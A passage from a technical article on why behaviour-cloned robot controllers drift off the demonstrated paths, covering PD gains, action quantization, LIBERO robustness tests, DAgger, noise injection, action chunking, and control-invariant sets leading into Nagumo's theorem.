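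Theorem 5, by contrast, gives conditions under which the extra cost of plain behaviour cloning grows only in proportion to H, even if the robot is unstable when left alone. The conditions are that the expert and the network are smooth, that the expert's closed loop is stable, and that the expert's states at each step after the first have a smooth probability density over some region, with few of them near the region's edge. The bound also increases with the number of coordinates and contains the factor C²/(1 − ρ)², which is 100 for C = 1 and ρ = 0.9.

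The spread matters because a smooth function that is small on average over a region extending in all directions must also be small near most points in that region. The network is then accurate throughout a tube around most of the expert's runs, so the tube argument applies. In the pair of systems, the demonstrations have no spread along x1. Injecting noise into the expert's actions can add this spread if the actions can push the state in every direction. But Theorem 5 bounds an average over starting states, so it doesn't rule out a rare start from which the robot leaves the safe set.

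Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated a four-coordinate version of system A, slightly less unstable than the one in their proof. They trained each network on 8,192 demonstrations and ran it for up to 32 steps, measuring the largest deviation along x1, which the expert holds at zero. During training, the plain cloned network's error on held-out demonstrations fell while its deviation in the closed loop rose. Controllers that output zero or random noise did worse at first, but their errors didn't accumulate, and they ended with less deviation than all the learned controllers. The comparison puts the learned controllers at a disadvantage because it measures only x1 and doesn't penalize a controller that does nothing for ignoring the rest of the task.

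### How far the worst case reaches

These lower bounds show that each algorithm fails on some system, not that it fails on a typical robot. A cloned controller that works for long runs therefore doesn't contradict Theorem 1. Foster and colleagues trained networks to imitate a simulated walking robot, which has continuous actions, and varied the length of the run. When they scaled the total reward to the same range for every length, the gap between the networks' reward and the expert's didn't grow with the length of the run.

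The bounds also depend on the learner not knowing the dynamics. If it knows them, and knows that the expert is stable, it can search only among controllers that stabilise the robot, and the sum of the action errors then limits how much worse the robot performs than the expert. Simchowitz and colleagues note that this search may take a lot of computation. One push on the real robot would be enough to tell the two systems apart, because with u = 0, a state with x1 = 0.1 and x2 = 0 moves to x1 = 0.125 in system A and to about −0.094 in system B. The theorem applies when engineers never make that push, or have so many directions to test that they miss the one that distinguishes the systems.

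The restriction to smooth controllers with simple noise matters too. Simchowitz and colleagues give the example x_next = ±ρx + u, where ρ is above 1 and the learner doesn't know the sign. A smooth controller fails for one of the two signs. A controller that alternates between u = −ρx and u = ρx brings x to exactly zero within two steps, because one of the two actions must cancel the ±ρx term. Choosing between them at random also works with high probability, though in rare runs of wrong choices x more than doubles at every step. For a broad class of such randomised controllers, Theorem 3 still shows that the error either grows exponentially or shrinks more slowly with new data than the error on the demonstrations does.

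Diffusion policies, which generate an action by gradually refining random noise, did better than plain cloning in the simulation. Action chunking, in which the network commits to several actions at once, did better still. The theorem also does not strictly cover ReLU networks, because their kinks make them non-differentiable. But a ReLU network is exactly linear on each piece, so the same argument about a applies if zero lies inside a piece.

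### How the motor controller changes the growth

On many robot arms, the network doesn't command forces directly. It outputs a target position, and a simple low-level controller turns the target into motor torque:

torque = K_p (target − position) − K_d × velocity + gravity compensation

K_p sets the stiffness, or how hard the arm pulls towards the target, and K_d sets the damping, which resists motion. Both gains affect how an error in the target becomes an error in the arm's position. Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, works this out for small deviations y from the expert's path. For a single joint of mass m and an error ξ in the target,

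m d²y/dt² = −K_p y − K_d dy/dt + K_p ξ

A higher stiffness pulls the arm back harder but also feeds more of the error into its motion. If ξ is fresh random noise of intensity σ² at each moment, the variance of y settles at σ²K_p/(2K_d), so an arm with low stiffness and high damping deviates least.

Seo simulated 50,000 one-second runs for each of four gain settings, using the same random errors for all four. The arm strayed beyond a fixed limit in 1% of runs with low stiffness and high damping, and in 75% with high stiffness and low damping. The other two combinations gave 22% and 26%. Deviations shrank most slowly under the safest setting, to 0.974 of their size at each step, compared with 0.819 under the worst. The safest setting therefore had a λ closer to 1, but its e was so much smaller that the arm still strayed less often.

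This analysis followed up on experiments by Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026) in *Tune to Learn*. They took one set of simulated demonstrations per task and recalculated the target positions for each gain setting, so that the arm followed nearly the same path and only the actions to be learned differed. In all six tasks they tested statistically, the networks succeeded significantly more often with soft, heavily damped gains. The targets were harder to predict with these gains, which raised the error on held-out demonstrations, but the arm filtered out more of the mistakes. When they replayed recorded actions with random noise added, the soft, damped arm usually still completed the task, while the stiff arm failed.

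They then repeated the process on a real arm, collecting 100 new demonstrations for each of four settings, and the soft, damped setting again performed best. Position data from several large public robot datasets suggest that most of these datasets were collected with stiff gains.

Seo also tested trained networks on a simulated task in which an arm moves a can. Failure here means leaving a tube around the expert's path.

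| Stiffness | Damping ratio | Error on held-out demonstrations | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.0 | 0.679 | 0% |
| 200 | 2.0 | 0.382 | 1.3% |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.714 | 21.3% |
| 200 | 0.5 | 0.270 | 89.3% |

The network with the lowest prediction error failed most often. These results are averages over only three training runs per setting, but the differences are large.

If the network's target is off by a constant ξ, the equation gives a deviation of y = ξ once the arm comes to rest, whatever the gains. Seo's formula also assumes that the errors don't depend on the deviation. In the pair of systems above, the damage occurs because each deviation causes the next error, so favourable values of K_p and K_d don't prove that the robot is stable under the network.

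### How rounding the actions changes the growth

Many recent robot models divide each action range into bins and predict the bin, as a language model predicts the next word. The list of actions is then finite, so exact matches and log-loss become possible again. But the robot executes a rounded action, which differs from the expert's by up to some ε_q. Cao and Xie (2026) ask whether this rounding error compounds exponentially in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*.

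They prove that it doesn't if the robot is stable and the network is smooth in a probabilistic sense: at two nearby states, it must choose the same bin with high probability. For experts that act with some randomness, the extra cost is then at most about

H √(log|Π|/n) + H² ε_q

The H² comes from the same reasoning as Ross and Bagnell's bound. Stability keeps the deviation proportional to ε_q, so the chance of choosing a different bin at each step is also proportional to ε_q. This can happen at any of the H steps, and each occurrence can spoil up to H steps. With H = 100 and ε_q = 0.001, the second term is 10, up to a constant, out of a maximum cost of 100. More demonstrations reduce only the first term.

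This smoothness condition is much stronger than a Lipschitz bound, which Cao and Xie show is not enough to prevent exponential growth. A deterministic expert can't satisfy it if its action varies continuously with the state, because the actions it takes in two neighbouring states then never match exactly. Cao and Xie use a weaker condition for such experts, which ignores differences of a few bin widths. Evenly spaced bins satisfy this condition when the expert is Lipschitz, and if the expert's Lipschitz constant is also small enough, the H² term disappears.

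Some robot models learn their list of representative actions from data instead of using evenly spaced bins. Cao and Xie construct a stable system with a smooth expert where such a list has a tiny average rounding error on the demonstrations, but the rounded expert still loses a constant amount at every step. This happens even with unlimited data, because the average can be small when the rounding errors for a few actions are large, and neighbouring states can get very different actions. Evenly spaced bins limit the rounding error for every action.

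Cao and Xie also propose a method that does not need the smoothness condition. The learner fits a model of the dynamics to the demonstrations, runs the network inside that model from the robot's actual starting state, and sends the list of actions to the robot. The network then receives only simulated states, which stay close to the demonstrated ones if the model is good, and the rounding term falls from H²ε_q to Hε_q. They prove that no method using only the rounded demonstrations can do better in general. But the robot does not adjust its actions to sensor readings during the run, so the method relies on disturbances dying out without correction.

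## Measuring and widening the region where a copied controller works

Small errors and outside pushes take a robot into states that no demonstration contains. Engineers can test a cloned controller in such states by deliberately starting the robot there and counting how often it completes its task. They can enlarge the set of states the controller handles by changing how they collect demonstrations or how the network outputs actions.

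### Starting the robot where no demonstration began

LIBERO is a set of 40 simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles household objects, such as putting a can of soup in a basket. By 2025 several networks succeeded in more than 95% of the standard test runs. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed the test conditions in seven ways: they moved or added objects, shifted the camera, altered the arm's starting pose, reworded the instruction, changed the lighting, replaced the textures of walls and tables, and degraded the images with blur or fog. They generated 14,000 cases, dropped those that all or most of their baseline networks solved, and balanced the rest, which left 10,030.

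In 1,550 of these cases, the change is a random shift in the arm's initial joint angles. OpenVLA, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm commands, succeeded in 76.5% of the standard runs but only 3.5% of these. OpenVLA-OFT, a later version that outputs several continuous actions at once, fell from 97.1% to 31.9%. Dropping the easy cases lowered these scores a little; OpenVLA-OFT had solved 37.2% of the cases with a changed starting pose before they were removed.

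Other tests suggest that the networks had partly memorised paths. When Fei and colleagues moved the target object, the success rate dropped sharply. When they named a different object in the instruction, the success rate fell almost to zero, and the arm usually still handled the object from the original task. In one run, the instruction was to pick up the butter, but the arm picked up the alphabet soup.

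Extra training data helped mainly where it added variety. Fei and colleagues replayed the recorded actions in scenes with new cameras, lighting, textures and distracting objects, and kept the runs that succeeded. They also varied the instructions and the image noise. This produced more than 20,000 new demonstrations, but none with a changed starting pose. Since the arm's starting pose and commands were the same, it must have followed nearly the same paths as before. Further training on this data raised the success rate of a version of OpenVLA-OFT from 55.6% to 92.8% in tests with changed cameras. The new training views were about 5 degrees from those test views. In tests with changed starting poses, the success rate rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

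### Newer networks on the same test

Networks from late 2026 do much better. In *RoboSeed*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) retrained the existing network ABot-M0 on LIBERO and tested it on the altered cases without further training. In *E0.5*, the X-Era AI Lab Team (2026) did the same with a network built on a pretrained model of 3D geometry. *ΔWAM* (2026) describes a network built on a pretrained video generator and fine-tuned on the official demonstrations.

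| Network | Standard tasks | Changed starting pose | Changed camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 3.5% | 0.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 31.9% | 56.4% |
| ABot-M0, retrained by Ma and colleagues | 96.8% | 60.8% | 65.7% |
| *E0.5* | 98.9% | 83.7% | 84.4% |
| *ΔWAM* | 98.2% | 96.2% | 60.9% |

The last four networks score within about two points of each other on the standard tasks, but their scores from changed starting poses differ by up to 64 points. Success on the standard tasks is therefore a poor measure of how far the working region extends.

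Recent networks can still do poorly when the starting pose changes. The network in *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Shi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) scored 88.4% on changed cameras but only 36.6% on changed starting poses. The region can also widen for one kind of change but not another. *ΔWAM* builds on an earlier network, Fast-WAM, and raised its score on changed starting poses from 44.5% to 96.2%, while the score on changed object layouts went from 60.7% to 58.4%.

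The training method behind that gain teaches the network to predict future video as well as actions. A second network, which simulates the robot, generates the video that would follow from each of eight slightly altered actions. Training then puts extra weight on the parts of the video that change with the action. This gives the first network some information that demonstrations lack about the dynamics near each demonstration, but that information is only as accurate as the simulation.

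Results from different papers can be compared only roughly. *ΔWAM* lists two results for another network, π0, on changed starting poses: 6.0% in its original entry and 40.8% in a rerun. Ma and colleagues also ran each altered case only once, so their score doesn't show whether a network would succeed in the same case twice.

Many of these networks were also trained on far more data than the LIBERO demonstrations. OpenVLA was trained on over 970,000 robot trajectories before its developers fine-tuned it, so a small overall dataset does not explain its 3.5% score. More robot data also does not reliably widen the region. Among the networks that *E0.5* lists with about 10,000 hours of robot pretraining, one scored 37.9% on changed starting poses and another scored 73.6%. The E0.5 network had no robot pretraining, though its geometry model was trained on a large amount of other data. *ΔWAM* used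 100 hours of robot video without action labels, on top of the video generator's own training. None of these scores measures what behaviour cloning achieves from the demonstrations alone.

All of these figures measure task success, not safety, so a run where the arm harmlessly misses the can counts as a failure, while a run where it knocks over a glass on the way to the basket may still count as a success. At 96.2%, about 59 of the 1,550 runs failed, and the score doesn't show how many of those would have damaged something.

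### Asking the expert about the learner's states

The most direct way to widen the region is to collect data where the network actually goes. DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, does this in a loop:

1. Engineers train a network on the expert's demonstrations.
2. The network drives the robot while a computer records the states it reaches.
3. The expert states which action it would have taken in each of those states.
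4. Engineers add these pairs to the data, retrain the network and return to the second step.

In the earlier two-coordinate system, a controller that always outputs zero fits the demonstrations perfectly, but one round of DAgger corrects it. When the controller drifts to x2 = 0.089, the expert labels that state with −0.062, and the only controller of the form u = k x2 that fits this label is the expert's own.

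But if each of the learner's runs starts at exactly x2 = 0 and nothing pushes it, the learner never leaves the line. Every new label is then zero, so further rounds teach it nothing, and a deviation caused by a push after deployment would still grow. DAgger corrects the mistakes the network makes from the starting states and under the disturbances that occur during data collection.

DAgger also requires a partly trained network to drive the robot, which can be dangerous, and an expert who can label states while the network is in control. A planning algorithm can do this easily, but a human driver may find it hard to say how firmly to brake without feeling the cart respond. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) found that DAgger could do worse than simpler methods at training a simulated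 humanoid, because the early networks performed so badly that their runs made poor training data.

### Adding noise while the expert acts

In noise injection, the expert controls the robot while the computer adds a small random amount to each action before sending it to the motors. This pushes the robot slightly off course, and the expert's corrections become part of the training data. The computer records the action the expert chose, without the noise, so that the network doesn't learn from noisy labels.

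In the two-coordinate system, suppose the noise w is uniform between −0.1 and 0.1. Under the expert, x2_next = 0.5 x2 + w, so x2 now varies within ±0.2, with a standard deviation of about 0.07, instead of staying at zero. Every recorded pair lies on the line u = −0.7 x2, so ordinary training can find the right slope.

The action doesn't affect x1, so neither the noise nor the network's errors can move it, and no data about that direction is needed. Zhang and colleagues show more generally that, when deviations are small, noise in the action spreads the state most along directions in which action errors build up, and barely spreads it along directions in which errors die out or never arise. The data therefore doesn't have to cover every direction around the demonstrations.

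Noise also makes the demonstrations differ between the two stable systems from the previous section, where they were identical because x1 was always zero. When noise moves x1 to 0.1 and x2 is zero, the expert in system A responds with u1 = −0.125 and the expert in system B with u1 = 0.094. A network trained on either system's recordings can then learn the right response for that system.

Zhang and colleagues prove that noise injection prevents exponential growth of the error even if the robot is unstable when left alone, without any further questions to the expert. They require that:

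- the dynamics and the expert are smooth, meaning that their slopes change at a limited rate;
- the candidate controllers have a bounded Lipschitz constant;
- the closed loop under the expert is stable, so that the effect of a disturbance fades;
- engineers record the expert's actions without the noise and collect some of the runs with no noise at all.

A robot that hits a wall or picks up a box breaks the first condition at the moment of contact, because its velocity or load changes abruptly. The guarantee also concerns the expected deviation from the expert over a given distribution of starting states, so, like the theorem on spread-out data in the previous section, it allows rare starting states from which the robot leaves the safe set.

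In one set of experiments, large enough random noise improved a simulated running robot's performance about as much as more elaborate methods that repeatedly consult the expert. One of these methods, DART, adjusts the noise to resemble the network's own errors.

### Steering the expert towards danger

Random noise pushes the cart away from the wall as often as towards it. If the noise is uniform between −0.3 and 0.3 metres per second squared and changes every tenth of a second, it typically changes the cart's speed by only about 0.05 metres per second over one second, ignoring the expert's corrections. A push that always points towards the wall, with an average strength of 0.15 metres per second squared, changes the speed by 0.15 metres per second in the same time. The cart therefore reaches dangerous states much sooner under the steady push, and the recordings then include the expert's recoveries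 from them.

*SAFE-GIL* (Ciftci, Chiu and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a data collection method. The method starts with a set of failure states, such as all positions inside an obstacle, and computes a value V(x) for each state x. V(x) is the smallest clearance the robot will ever have if it starts at x, assuming the control keeps that clearance as large as possible while the disturbance makes it as small as possible. If V(x) is zero or negative, even the best control cannot guarantee that the robot avoids failure.

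During a demonstration, the disturbance always pushes the robot in the direction that lowers V fastest. Its maximum strength varies randomly at each step between zero and a chosen limit, so the recordings contain both mild and severe situations. The robot executes the expert's action plus the disturbance, but the computer records only the expert's action. The network then trains by ordinary behaviour cloning.

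In the main test, a simulated wheeled robot moved at 1 metre per second through a field of obstacles, and its controller could only choose how fast to turn. The expert was a planning algorithm. Ciftci and colleagues trained ten networks for each setting and ran them from 100 random starting states:

| Limit on the disturbance, as a share of the maximum turning rate | Collision rate | Average cost of collision-free runs |
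|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 19% | 2,975 |
| 0.4 | 11% | 3,089 |
| 0.6 | 7% | 3,156 |

As the limit rose, the collision rate fell by almost two thirds, while a combined penalty for distance to the goal, contact with obstacles and control effort rose by 6%. SAFE-GIL's advantage over plain behaviour cloning was largest when there were few demonstrations. Combining SAFE-GIL with DAgger gave fewer collisions than DAgger alone and better task performance than SAFE-GIL alone.

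Ciftci and colleagues also tried two kinds of random noise and DART, none of which made the robot safer. Zhang and colleagues obtained good results with random noise, but they measured how closely the robot follows the expert and how well it performs on average, rather than safety. A collision depends on a few states close to an obstacle, and random noise seldom reaches those states.

Unlike behaviour cloning, the method needs an approximate model of the dynamics and a description of the failure states. It also needs V. For the wheeled robot, which has three state coordinates, computing V on a grid of 101 points per coordinate, or about a million points, took 17 seconds. With twelve coordinates the same grid would have about 10^24 points, so Ciftci and colleagues used a neural network to approximate V for a real quadrotor. An error in V makes the disturbance less well aimed, but it does not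 make the recorded expert actions wrong.

A collision rate of 7% is still far from forward invariance. Computing V identifies states from which a suitable controller could avoid the obstacles, but it doesn't show that the trained network outputs the necessary actions there.

### When the disturbance is too strong

Too strong a disturbance can make the training data worse. A steady push of 0.6 metres per second squared towards the wall cuts the cart's full braking from 1 to 0.4, which lengthens its stopping distance at 1 metre per second from 0.5 to 1.25 metres. With a push of 1, the cart can't slow down. The recordings would still contain the expert's correct action, full braking, but many would end in a collision without a recovery.

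Ciftci and colleagues report that too strong a disturbance in their method leads to states from which the expert may fail to recover. It also shifts the data away from normal operation, which makes the network worse at its task. The 6% rise in cost in their experiment is an early sign of that shift.

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues proved that random noise can leave a network inaccurate on the path the expert follows without noise, even if the expert always recovers and the network learns accurate actions for the noisy runs. This can happen in a nonlinear system because noise can shift the average path as well as spread the states around it.

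One can construct two smooth experts that a single noise-free run can tell apart. If all the runs contain noise of size σ, any learning algorithm will, with high probability, have a squared error of at least a constant times σ⁴ for one of the two experts. Doubling the noise raises this minimum sixteenfold, and more demonstrations of the same kind don't remove it. The proof of this minimum applies to robots with many action coordinates.

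Using less noise reduces the shift but also gives the network less information about how to recover. Mixing noisy runs with noise-free ones works better, because the noise-free runs provide examples of the path the network should follow and the noisy runs examples of how to return to it.

### Executing actions in chunks

Action chunking changes how the network controls the robot without changing the demonstrations. The network receives the state once and outputs a list of actions, and the robot executes several of them before the network receives the state again. Ignoring sensor readings during those actions can prevent the network from amplifying its own errors, although feedback usually helps keep a robot on course.

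If a network controlling system A from the previous section copies the demonstrated action, u1 = −0.375 x2, and ignores x1, any deviation in x1 grows by 25% per step. This happens because the network cancels the system's own correction through x2.

Now suppose the network outputs a whole chunk. From a state with a given x2, it has learned the list −0.375 x2, −0.1875 x2 and so on, because x2 halves at each step in the recordings. If x1 = 0.01 and x2 = 0, every action on the list is zero. While the robot executes the list, x2 falls and pulls x1 back, and the network does not interfere. A chunk of ℓ steps multiplies x1 by 0.875^ℓ × (1 + 3ℓ/7):

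| Steps per chunk | Change in x1 over the chunk |
|---|---|
| 1 | × 1.25 |
| 5 | × 1.61 |
| 10 | × 1.39 |
| 15 | × 1.002 |
| 16 | × 0.93 |
| 20 | × 0.66 |
| 30 | × 0.25 |

With chunks of 16 steps or more, the deviation shrinks from one chunk to the next. In system B, the same network shrinks deviations in x1 for any chunk length. A single chunked network can therefore stabilise both systems, which no smooth step-by-step controller that fits the recordings can do.

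Zhang and colleagues prove a general version for robots that are stable without any feedback, as systems A and B are. They assume that the underlying controllers have a bounded Lipschitz constant, and that the network's chunks are those of a controller that is stable in some model of the dynamics, even if that model doesn't match the real robot. If the chunks are long enough, the total squared deviation from the expert's run is at most a constant times the total squared error on the demonstrations. This constant doesn't depend on the length of the run, and the required chunk length grows only logarithmically with the constants that describe the robot and the controller.

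This works only if the robot executes the chunk of predicted actions. The theorem gives no guarantee for a controller that predicts 16 actions but executes only the first before predicting again from a new observation. In a simulated task where an arm hangs up a tool, executing somewhat longer chunks raised the success rate sharply, while the number of predicted actions mattered much less.

Many robot arms come close to meeting the stability condition, because a low-level controller continually pulls the arm towards a target position, but a robot that needs constant correction from the network does not meet it. In the system x2_next = 1.2 x2 + u, a small deviation in x2 at the start of a 16-step chunk grows about 18-fold before the network receives its next observation.

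Chunking can also make a robot less safe when its surroundings change. At ten steps per second, a 16-step chunk takes 1.6 seconds. In that time, a cart moving at 1 metre per second travels 1.6 metres, more than three times its stopping distance, without reacting to a person who steps in front of it. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it bounds deviations from the expert's run in a fixed environment.

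### What 500 runs without a failure establish

After widening the region, engineers will usually test the robot again. Suppose it completes 500 runs without a failure. If the runs are independent and each fails with probability p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^500, which is about 5% at p = 0.006. Engineers can therefore rule out failure rates above about 0.6% with 95% confidence, but they can't rule out lower rates. At 50 runs a day, a rate of 0.6% means about two failures a week.

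Tests from random starting states can easily miss a violation of forward invariance. If one starting state in a thousand leads the robot out of the safe set C, there is a 61% chance that 500 random starts will include none of these states.

The calculation also assumes that the engineers tested one finished network. Each round of DAgger or retraining produces a new network, and earlier runs don't count as tests of it. If engineers keep retraining until a network passes, the pass is weaker evidence that the network rarely fails. A network that fails in 1% of runs has a 0.7% chance of passing 500 in a row, but among 20 such networks the chance that at least one passes is about 12%.

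Even a carefully measured success rate applies only to conditions like those in the test. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven robot networks with and without 22 kinds of disturbance, such as delayed commands, faulty position readings and partly covered cameras. The networks succeeded in 79% to 97% of runs without disturbances and in 40% to 63% when averaged over all the disturbances.

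A controller that handles a mild disturbance can still fail under a stronger version of it. Under slight motion blur, OpenVLA-OFT kept about 60% of its undisturbed success rate, but under strong blur it kept only 2%. Disturbances also need to be tested in combination, because when Fei and colleagues applied two changes at once, OpenVLA-OFT did worse than it would have if their effects had been independent.

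Engineers should test more conditions, because each one can reveal failures to correct. But a robot with continuous state has infinitely many states, and the network acts at only finitely many of them in each run. To say anything certain about the states in between, engineers need a further assumption, such as a limit on how fast the closed loop's behaviour changes from one state to the next, and data dense enough to make that limit useful.

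## The difference between being safe now and being able to stay safe

Any claim about untested states must specify which states it covers. The constraint set S of currently harmless states is usually too large for such a claim, because some of them lead unavoidably to failure.

Take a car driving straight towards a wall. Its state consists of the distance d to the wall in metres and the speed v towards it in metres per second. The action u is the braking, from 0 when the car coasts to a = 6 metres per second squared at full braking:

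dd/dt = −v

dv/dt = −u

The brakes hold the car once it stops, so v never falls below zero. S contains every state with d ≥ 0.

At 10 metres per second, the car needs v²/(2a) = 100/12 = 8.33 metres to stop. Suppose the wall is 5 metres away. The car has not crashed, so its state is in S. Even if it brakes fully now, it will hit the wall 0.6 seconds later at 6.3 metres per second.

### Sets that some controller can keep

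A set is control invariant if, from every state in it, some permitted action keeps the state inside. The car has many such sets within S. The states with v = 0 form one, since a stopped car can stay stopped. Another consists of the states with d ≥ v²/6, from which the car can stop using only half its maximum braking.

If two sets are control invariant, so is their union, because each state in the union can use the action that works for the set it came from. The union of all the control invariant sets within S is therefore the largest one. Mathematicians call it the viability kernel, while Cao and Borrelli call it the maximal control invariant set. It contains exactly the states from which some sequence of permitted actions keeps the robot in S for ever. For the car, it is

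C = {(d, v) : h(d, v) ≥ 0 and v ≥ 0}, where h = d − v²/(2a)

The function h is the distance that would remain if the car braked fully until it stopped. If h is negative, the car will crash even if it brakes fully, and braking more gently makes the crash worse.

A check that covers only a short time ahead gives a set that is too large. The next table shows how far from the wall a car moving at 10 metres per second must be to avoid hitting it for a given time under full braking.

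| Time without a crash | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.97 m |
| 0.5 s | 4.25 m |
| 1.0 s | 7.00 m |
| 1.5 s | 8.25 m |
| for ever | 8.33 m |

The car 5 metres from the wall passes a half-second check and crashes a tenth of a second later. *TAIL-Safe* (2026), which describes a safety monitor for cloned controllers, likewise notes that a state can score well on a local check and still lead to failure. The monitor therefore estimates the smallest safety margin over the rest of the run. This estimate comes from a trained network, so it is only empirical evidence that the run will succeed.

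The formula for h follows from a general recipe for robots with limited actuators, given in *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan et al., 2019). The designer picks an emergency manoeuvre and defines h(x) as the smallest clearance the robot would have while carrying out that manoeuvre from x. Full braking gives d − v²/12. Half braking gives d − v²/6, which defines a smaller set that the car can still stay inside. A poor choice of manoeuvre therefore excludes some usable states but doesn't admit dangerous ones, as long as the model of the dynamics is right.

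The gap between S and the viability kernel depends on how strongly the robot can act. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) computes the states from which failure is inevitable for two simulated vehicles near a round obstacle. Both vehicles moved forward at 0.6 by default, and a disturbance could push them by up to 0.6 along each axis. The more agile vehicle could change its forward speed by up to 1.5, so it could back away at 0.9. The other could change its speed by only 0.7, so it could back away at no more than 0.1, and it also turned more slowly. As a result, failure was inevitable from a larger set of states for the less agile vehicle. For a robot that can stop or turn almost instantly, S and the viability kernel nearly coincide.

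### Sets that a particular controller keeps

Control invariance depends on the robot and its permitted actions, while forward invariance also depends on the controller. Every forward invariant set within S is control invariant, since the controller's actions keep the state inside. But a control invariant set may not be forward invariant, because the controller may not choose the actions that would keep the state inside.

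An expert who coasts until h reaches zero and then brakes fully will stop exactly at the wall from any state in C, so C is forward invariant. Suppose a network starts braking at the same moment as the expert but applies only 95% of the force, giving a deceleration of 5.7 metres per second squared. From 10 metres per second, it needs 8.77 metres to stop but has only 8.33, so it hits the wall at 2.2 metres per second.

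Starting further back does not help this network. From 100 metres away, the car coasts until it is 8.33 metres from the wall, starts braking, and hits the wall at the same speed as when it starts closer. The only states in S that the network keeps safe for ever are those in which the car is already at rest, so a 5% error in one action has reduced the forward invariant part of S from all of C to those states.

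The network can stay safe by braking sooner. If it decelerates at 5.7 as soon as d falls to v²/11.4, the states with d ≥ v²/11.4 form a forward invariant set. That set is only slightly smaller than C, but to stay in it, the network must brake earlier than the expert does.

Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026), in *To Do or Not to Do*, apply control invariance to cloned controllers that use cameras. They construct a region in which the camera can see the goal and the network can recognise it. They assume the robot arm can move immediately in any direction, which makes any region with a smooth boundary control invariant. The car's steering and brakes don't allow this, so the same argument would not work for it.

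The argument shows that some command keeps the arm in the region, not that the cloned network gives that command. A recovery controller therefore adjusts the network's commands. With it, the success rate on a simulated lifting task without clutter rose from 40–93%, depending on the network and the number of trials, to at least 98%. On a real arm without clutter, it rose from 55–70% to about 85%. These results are for the network and the recovery controller together, and the real arm's remaining failures show that the modelled region did not ensure success at the task.

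### Sets that survive bounded disturbances

So far the equations have described the car's motion exactly. Suppose a slope or a gust can add an unknown acceleration w of up to 0.6 metres per second squared, so that dv/dt = −u + w. Full braking then guarantees a deceleration of only 5.4 metres per second squared. If the car starts from a state with h = 0, a steady push towards the wall causes a crash even under full braking, so no controller can guarantee that the car stays in C.

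A set is robustly control invariant if each state in it has an action that keeps the state in the set for every disturbance w within the bound. The controller must choose this action without knowing which w will occur. For the car, the largest such set is d ≥ v²/10.8, which requires 9.26 metres at 10 metres per second. According to ictoolbox's *Set Invariance and Constrained Control*, an online introduction, a controller can guarantee that the constraints hold for all time under bounded disturbances if and only if the state lies in a set of this kind.

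*Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs* (Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2026) defines the matching property for a fixed neural network controller. A set is robustly forward invariant if no disturbance signal within the bound can push the closed-loop system's state out of it.

An engineer can also treat an action error as a disturbance. If a network's braking falls short of the expert's by at most 0.3, the engineer can compute the set for a deceleration of 5.7 instead of 6. This bound must hold in every state of the set, not just the recorded ones.

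The bound is also essential. If w were random noise with a bell-shaped distribution, a large enough push would eventually come, and the engineer could only limit the probability of leaving. The same car therefore has several different answers to how close it may safely be to the wall at 10 metres per second:

| Set | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| Constraint set S | 0 m |
| Viability kernel C | 8.33 m |
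| Set kept by a network that brakes at 95% but starts early enough | 8.77 m |
| Largest robustly control invariant set for pushes up to 0.6 | 9.26 m |
| Set that half braking can keep | 16.67 m |

### Nagumo's theorem

An engineer can prove forward invariance without computing every trajectory. A trajectory that leaves a set must cross its boundary, so it is enough to check the direction of motion there. Mitio Nagumo turned this observation into a theorem in 1942.

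Write the closed loop as dx/dt = F(x), where F includes the controller. Let C = {x : h(x) ≥ 0}, and assume that:

- F is locally Lipschitz and each trajectory continues for all time;
- h is continuously differentiable;
- the gradient ∇h is not zero at any state where h = 0.

Then C is forward invariant if and only if

∇h(x) · F(x) ≥ 0 at every x with h(x) = 0

The left-hand side is dh/dt, the rate at which h changes along the trajectory. The condition allows the state to move inwards or along the boundary, but not outwards.

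The Lipschitz assumption matters when the robot can at best move along the boundary. Take the set x ≤ 0 and the rule dx/dt = 2√|x|. At the boundary x = 0 the velocity is zero, so the inequality holds. One solution starting there stays at zero, but x = t² is also a solution, and it leaves the set immediately. *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions* (Menner and Lavretsky, 2024) gives the original results for both cases. If F is only continuous, the boundary condition ensures that at least one solution stays in the set. With a Lipschitz-type condition as well, all solutions stay in it.

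In outline, the proof of that extension bounds how fast the state's distance from the set can grow. The distance starts at zero and grows at a rate of at most K times itself, where K is the constant in the condition, so it stays at zero and the state remains in the set.

The gradient assumption rules out a different failure. The function h = −x³ also describes the set x ≤ 0. If dx/dt = 1, every state moves right and out of the set. The inequality still holds at the boundary, but only because h is flat there, which makes dh/dt = −3x² equal to zero.

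Some sets have corners, where no single gradient describes the boundary. The general form of the theorem replaces the gradient with the tangent cone, which contains the directions that point into the set or along its boundary. *Navigation in Unknown Environments Using Safety Velocity Cones* (2020) explains that this cone restricts motion only at the boundary, since a short enough move in any direction from an interior state stays inside the set. *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* (2021) states the theorem in this form for closed sets, assuming that each starting state has exactly one trajectory. If the system is subject to disturbances, every velocity that a permitted disturbance could cause must lie in the cone, as in *Robust Safety Filter Synthesis for Quaternion Attitude Dynamics* (2025).

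For the car, the gradient of h is (1, −v/6), which is never zero, and

dh/dt = −v + vu/6 = −v(1 − u/6)

While the car is moving, this is negative unless u = 6. On the boundary of C, full braking is therefore the only action that works, and the copy that brakes at 95% fails at every speed above zero. (The braking drops abruptly to zero when the car stops, so the theorem applies only while it moves. A car at rest stays where it is.)

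### The barrier condition

Nagumo's theorem constrains the controller only when the state reaches the boundary, but engineers usually want a rule that acts earlier. One early approach was to require dh/dt ≥ 0 throughout C. This is far too strict, because the car would have to brake fully whenever it moved, even a kilometre from the wall.

The barrier condition used today lets h fall, but more slowly as it approaches zero:

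dh/dt ≥ −α(h) for every x in C

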